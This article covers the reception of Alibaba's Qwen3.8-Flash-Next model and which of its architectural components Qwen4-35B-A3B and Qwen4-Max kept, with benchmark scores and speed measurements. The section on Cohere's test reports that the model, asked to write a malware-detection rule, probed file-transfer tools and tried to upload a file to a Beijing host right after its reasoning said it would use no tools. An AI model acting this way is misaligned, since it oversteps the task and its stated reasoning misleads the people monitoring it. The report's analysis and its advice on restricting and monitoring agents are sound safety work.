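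## How was the release received, and did Qwen4 keep the architecture?

Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first Qwen4 model with open weights, kept all the main components of Flash-Next's architecture, mostly at a smaller size. Qwen4-Max, the flagship, probably kept them too, but its weights are closed, so outsiders can't check. Flash-Next had more than three million downloads in its first two months. Critics objected mainly to its licence, to the broad claims about its abilities, and to a rare upload attempt in a security test.

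### What did people make of Flash-Next?

The download figure comes from KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: Upload-Versuch nach Peking* (2026), a German article that gives the Hugging Face count as of 27 October. The count excludes the many compressed versions that other people offer. It also doesn't show how many users the model has, because one company can download the same files many times.

Much of the launch coverage only passed on Alibaba's figures. OODA Loop, for example, repeated the claim of one-ninth the training cost. Reports from people who ran the model are more useful, though the early ones were informal. Willison used the two most heavily compressed files Unsloth offered to draw pelicans, a test he often gives new models. His favourite drawing came from the larger file at the highest reasoning setting. Because the files were so compressed, his results are weak evidence of the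 full model's quality.

Manuel Herranz, who runs the language-technology company Pangeanic, wrote in *Qwen3.8 Flash and the New Economics of Sovereign AI* that the release "still matters enormously", but he rejected the idea that Flash-Next was only slightly behind Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' results support him, since Fable 5.1 scored 53 on its index and Flash-Next scored 40. He also objected that the evidence covers coding and agent work far better than translation or fluency in many languages. This complaint is fair, because Alibaba's multilingual tests of the base model cover mathematics and knowledge but not translation.

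At launch, Constantin pointed out that the benchmark scores were Alibaba's own. Artificial Analysis has since confirmed the lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Constantin also read the n-gram table as a response to American export controls, because a design that needs less GPU memory suits a company that can't buy the best chips. Export controls may well have encouraged Alibaba, but cheaper memory appeals to any developer, and Google used a similar idea in Gemma 3n to fit a model on phones.

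### The upload attempt in Cohere's test

The most serious criticism came on 26 October from Cohere, a Canadian company that develops its own models. Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Flash-Next had tried to send a file from a closed test environment to a storage location in Beijing.

KIberblick reports that Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious software. The model instead checked which file-transfer tools were installed and tried to upload a short test text to Alibaba Cloud. The upload failed because the environment had no outside connection. Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

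Cohere put the rate of this behaviour at less than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the task again. A company whose agents take ten million steps a week could still see up to 100 such attempts in that time.

Cohere then gave the model the start of the same transcript, followed by a half-written network command, and had it continue the text hundreds of times. The most common destination in the continuations was an Alibaba Cloud host. Critics replied that such a command prompts the model to fill in an address, and that the addresses also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts. Nobody had run the same test on other models, so it isn't clear whether Flash-Next is unusual. The news site VentureBeat looked for the storage location and found that it didn't exist.

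Cohere's Nick Frosst said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). His claim is broad, but it is based on one recorded attempt by one model. Cohere also sells models to governments and benefits if those governments distrust Chinese models.

Cohere says the model may have picked up the habit while training in environments that used Alibaba's servers, or someone may have built the behaviour in deliberately. The first explanation seems more likely, and there is no evidence for the second. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October. Either way, KIberblick is right that operators should let an agent connect only to approved destinations and should monitor its commands as well as its reasoning.

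Alibaba addressed safety more directly when it launched Qwen4-Max three weeks later. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills but kept data for defensive security work. It also added training to reduce the risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither measure is aimed at an agent that uploads files without being asked.

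### What is known about Qwen4-Max?

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, after a limited preview that began on the 11th. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and it accepts text, images and video, up to a million tokens. Its weights are closed. Alibaba had released a Max model's weights only once before, in August, so this was a return to its usual practice, though Stan contrasts the closed weights with those of earlier Qwen flagships.

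In 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, Alibaba credits the model's performance to an innovative architecture and better training, without naming any component. PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026), an article on a Korean developer forum, describes Qwen4-Max as having the same structure as Flash-Next. This is probably right, since Alibaba had announced that Qwen4 would use this architecture and the smaller Qwen4 model does. But the description comes from the article rather than from Alibaba, and there is no configuration file to check it against.

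Qwen4-Max's parameter count doesn't show which architecture it uses either. Qwen3.8-Max, which uses the older design, also has 2.4 trillion parameters, and the total doesn't show whether an n-gram table is included. GDN, QSA, Gated Residual, the n-gram table and the optimizer are therefore all unconfirmed for Qwen4-Max.

Its results are strong but uneven. Stan reports that it scored 75.7 on DeepSWE 1.1, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (74.2), but 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well behind Opus 5.5 (59.6) and Kimi K3.1 (67.2).

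### Which components did Qwen4-35B-A3B keep?

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, 100 days after Flash-Next. The 35 billion parameters in its name, about 3 billion of them active, exclude the n-gram table and the drafting module. Qwen's page for the model includes both and lists 57 billion.

| Component | Flash-Next | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 36 of 48 layers | 30 of 40 layers | Kept |
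| Qwen Sparse Attention | 12 layers, up to 512 blocks of four tokens | 10 layers, up to 512 blocks of four tokens | Kept |
| Gated Residual | Four branches, gates narrowed to 320 numbers | Four branches, gates narrowed to 256 numbers | Kept, scaled down |
| N-gram table | 51 billion parameters, feeding layer 2 | 20 billion parameters, feeding layer 2 | Kept, scaled down |
| Experts per token | 10 of 512, plus one shared | 8 of 256, plus one shared | Kept, less sparse |
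| Multi-token prediction | 4 billion parameters | 2 billion parameters | Kept, scaled down |
| Native context window | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens | Four times as long |
| Optimizer | Muon for most parameters | Unknown | Unknown |

The sizes are smaller because the model is narrower. Flash-Next represents each token as 2,560 numbers and Qwen4-35B-A3B as 2,048, and in both the gates narrow to exactly an eighth of that. The table also scales with this width. Kellogg (2026) explains in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* that Qwen4-35B-A3B reads sixteen rows of 128 numbers for each token, which together make 2,048.

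Those dimensions imply about 160 million rows, half as many as in Flash-Next. If the vocabulary is unchanged, each of the sixteen lookups has about 40 times as many rows as the vocabulary has tokens. In the Qwen team's earlier experiments, a table of 20 times the vocabulary brought most of the gain in test scores, so halving the number of rows probably lowers scores only slightly. The table still holds a larger share of the model's parameters, about 37% (not counting the drafting module) compared with 29% in Flash-Next.

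The context window changed most. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes the million-token window as native, so users no longer have to turn on YaRN. Only a test such as MRCR can show whether Qwen4 is better than Flash-Next at telling similar passages apart in very long texts.

The optimizer is unknown because a configuration file doesn't record how the team trained the model. Alibaba had good reason to keep Muon because it made training much more stable.

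In a discussion on Flash-Next's Hugging Face page, a user asked for Qwen4 to adopt GatedDeltaNet-2, Nvidia's newer version of Gated DeltaNet. The published description of Qwen4-35B-A3B still lists Gated DeltaNet. A commenter in the discussion guessed that the newer version needs too much computation.

#### The old 35B model with new parts

In Hugging Face's *Architectural Comparison*, a user found that Qwen's previous models of this size, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had identical designs. Both had 40 layers, a width of 2,048 numbers per token, and three GDN layers followed by one layer of gated attention. Qwen4-35B-A3B has the same number of layers, width and three-to-one pattern, but the team replaced gated attention with QSA, widened the residual path and added the n-gram table. It had previewed all three changes in Flash-Next.

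#### Did the preview help developers prepare?

One purpose of the preview was to give outside developers time to write the necessary code, but it seems to have only partly succeeded. Flash-Next's model type on Hugging Face is "qwen4_exp", while the new model's is "qwen4_moe". Software uses the model type to choose which code to run, so support for one doesn't automatically cover the other.

On 6 December, PyTorchKR found that vLLM supported Qwen4-35B-A3B only in its development version and a special image. SGLang's code for the model was in a special image and a proposed change the project had not yet accepted. Even so, people could run the model in several programs from the first day, partly because Hugging Face had worked with the Qwen team in advance. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) presented it as a model for people's own devices.

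### Is the new model better?

Qwen4-35B-A3B comes close to Flash-Next with half as many active parameters. It scores higher on six of the twelve tests that Alibaba published for both models and lower on the other six. 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) reports that it leads 61.8 to 58.7 on DeepSWE 1.1. On FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a harder programming test, it trails 16.1 to 27.1, its largest deficit on the twelve tests.

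It also scores lower than Flash-Next on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, at 24.7 against 28.5. Flash-Next's score of 40 was on an older version of the index with easier tests. The two models share an architecture, so the comparison mainly reflects differences in size and training. The new model's good results on some agent tasks suggest that Alibaba's training had improved since August.

Qwen4-35B-A3B also responds to three complaints about Flash-Next:

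- **The licence.** The new model has the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies no longer need a separate agreement with Alibaba, but this applies to the small model only.
- **Memory.** A 3-bit version needs about 18 GB with the n-gram table on an SSD, according to Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*. Unsloth's smallest file for Flash-Next is 72.5 GB, including its table.
- **Long reasoning.** Flash-Next uses far more tokens per task than Claude Sonnet 5. Alibaba says Qwen4 takes fewer steps and thinks for less time at every reasoning setting, but this is the company's own claim.

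#### What the new components cost in speed

In InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, Mark Bartlett independently measured the overhead of the new parts. He ran the model on an RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, the day after its release and compared it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at the same level of compression.

| Setup | Writing (tokens per second) | Reading a 512-token prompt (tokens per second) |
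|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 173.2 | 5,891 |
| Qwen4, table in system memory | 126.6 | 4,614 |
| Qwen4, table on SSD | 123.5 | 3,585 |

Qwen4 generated text 27% more slowly than the older model when its table was in system memory, although both have about 3 billion active parameters. One likely reason is the four-branch residual path, which moves more data at every layer. Another could be that developers haven't yet optimised the new code. The gap was about the same after 8,192 tokens of text, but the test didn't reach the lengths at which QSA should help. The Qwen team measured gains from QSA only from about 64,000 tokens. People who mostly have short conversations may therefore find Qwen4 slower than its predecessor.

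The SSD result supports the case for the n-gram table. Moving the table from system memory to the SSD slowed text generation by only 2%, though it slowed prompt processing by 22%. When InsiderLLM forced the table onto the graphics card with a more compressed version, speed fell from 138.8 to 2.25 tokens per second. The software probably mishandled the table, because reading sixteen short rows should be easy for a GPU.

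Drafting tokens with multi-token prediction didn't help on this card either. It slowed the model to between 82% and 98% of its normal speed, whereas LMSYS had measured an 80% speedup for Flash-Next on a much more powerful card.

### How closely did Qwen3.5 follow its own preview?

Qwen3-Next had previewed Qwen3.5 in much the same way, and Qwen3.5 also followed its preview closely, keeping multi-token prediction and the three-to-one pattern of GDN and gated attention layers. Even the small dense models use this pattern. Qwen's description of Qwen3.5-4B lists 32 layers in groups of three GDN layers and one gated attention layer, with an ordinary feed-forward network in place of the experts.

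That precedent suggests future small Qwen4 models will keep GDN and QSA, even if they have no experts. It is weaker evidence on whether they will keep the n-gram table, which would make up a large share of a very small model's download.

Alibaba took 82 days to go from Flash-Next to Qwen4-Max, compared with 158 days from Qwen3-Next to the first Qwen3.5 model. But outsiders could confirm the outcome sooner in the earlier case because the first Qwen3.5 model had open weights.

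### Have other developers adopted the design?

N-gram tables are the clearest case of a wider trend that Alibaba didn't start. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also uses them and came out two weeks after Flash-Next, too soon for DeepSeek to have copied the idea from Alibaba. GDN and Muon also came from other researchers.

QSA and Gated Residual are more specific to Qwen. Outside Alibaba, most known uses are in work based on Flash-Next's weights, such as Krause's version for phones and Nguyen and Trinh's puzzle solver. It is unclear whether another company has trained a new model with either.

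Kellogg is enthusiastic about the table because he sees it as a step toward a "cognitive core", a small model that reasons well and looks up obscure facts elsewhere. The evidence supports only a weaker version of this idea. In Han and colleagues' test, Flash-Next lost much of its factual recall without the table but still answered most quiz questions, so the main model itself holds a lot of factual knowledge. Its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell by only 5%, whereas Kellogg reports a 38% drop when the table was switched off in DeepSeek's Engram research. How cleanly the table separates facts from reasoning seems to depend on the model.

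He also proposes updating only the table when facts change, the way a company updates a database. In one study he cites, training only the table preserved more of a model's existing mathematics and coding ability than LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, but taught the model less of the new material.

### Is Flash-Next still useful now that Qwen4 exists?

Flash-Next has no direct replacement yet. On 6 December, the Qwen4 collection on Hugging Face contained only Qwen4-35B-A3B, in 16-bit and 8-bit versions. Alibaba has promised more small and medium-sized open models. Until a larger one is released, Flash-Next is the stronger choice with this architecture for people who have enough memory to run it on their own hardware, especially for difficult programming.

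The three million downloads were counted before Qwen4's release, so they can't show how many people have switched. Comments on the previous generation hint at how users might choose. In a March discussion on Hacker News (2026), one user preferred Qwen3.5 to the models based on Qwen3-Next. Another still preferred the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for using tools and understanding complex code, and thought Coder-Next was better because it was larger. Flash-Next is larger than Qwen4-35B-A3B by a similar margin.

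The new model is cheaper per token. In Singapore, Alibaba charges $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.36 per million output tokens for it, compared with $0.15 and $0.47 for Qwen3.8-Flash.
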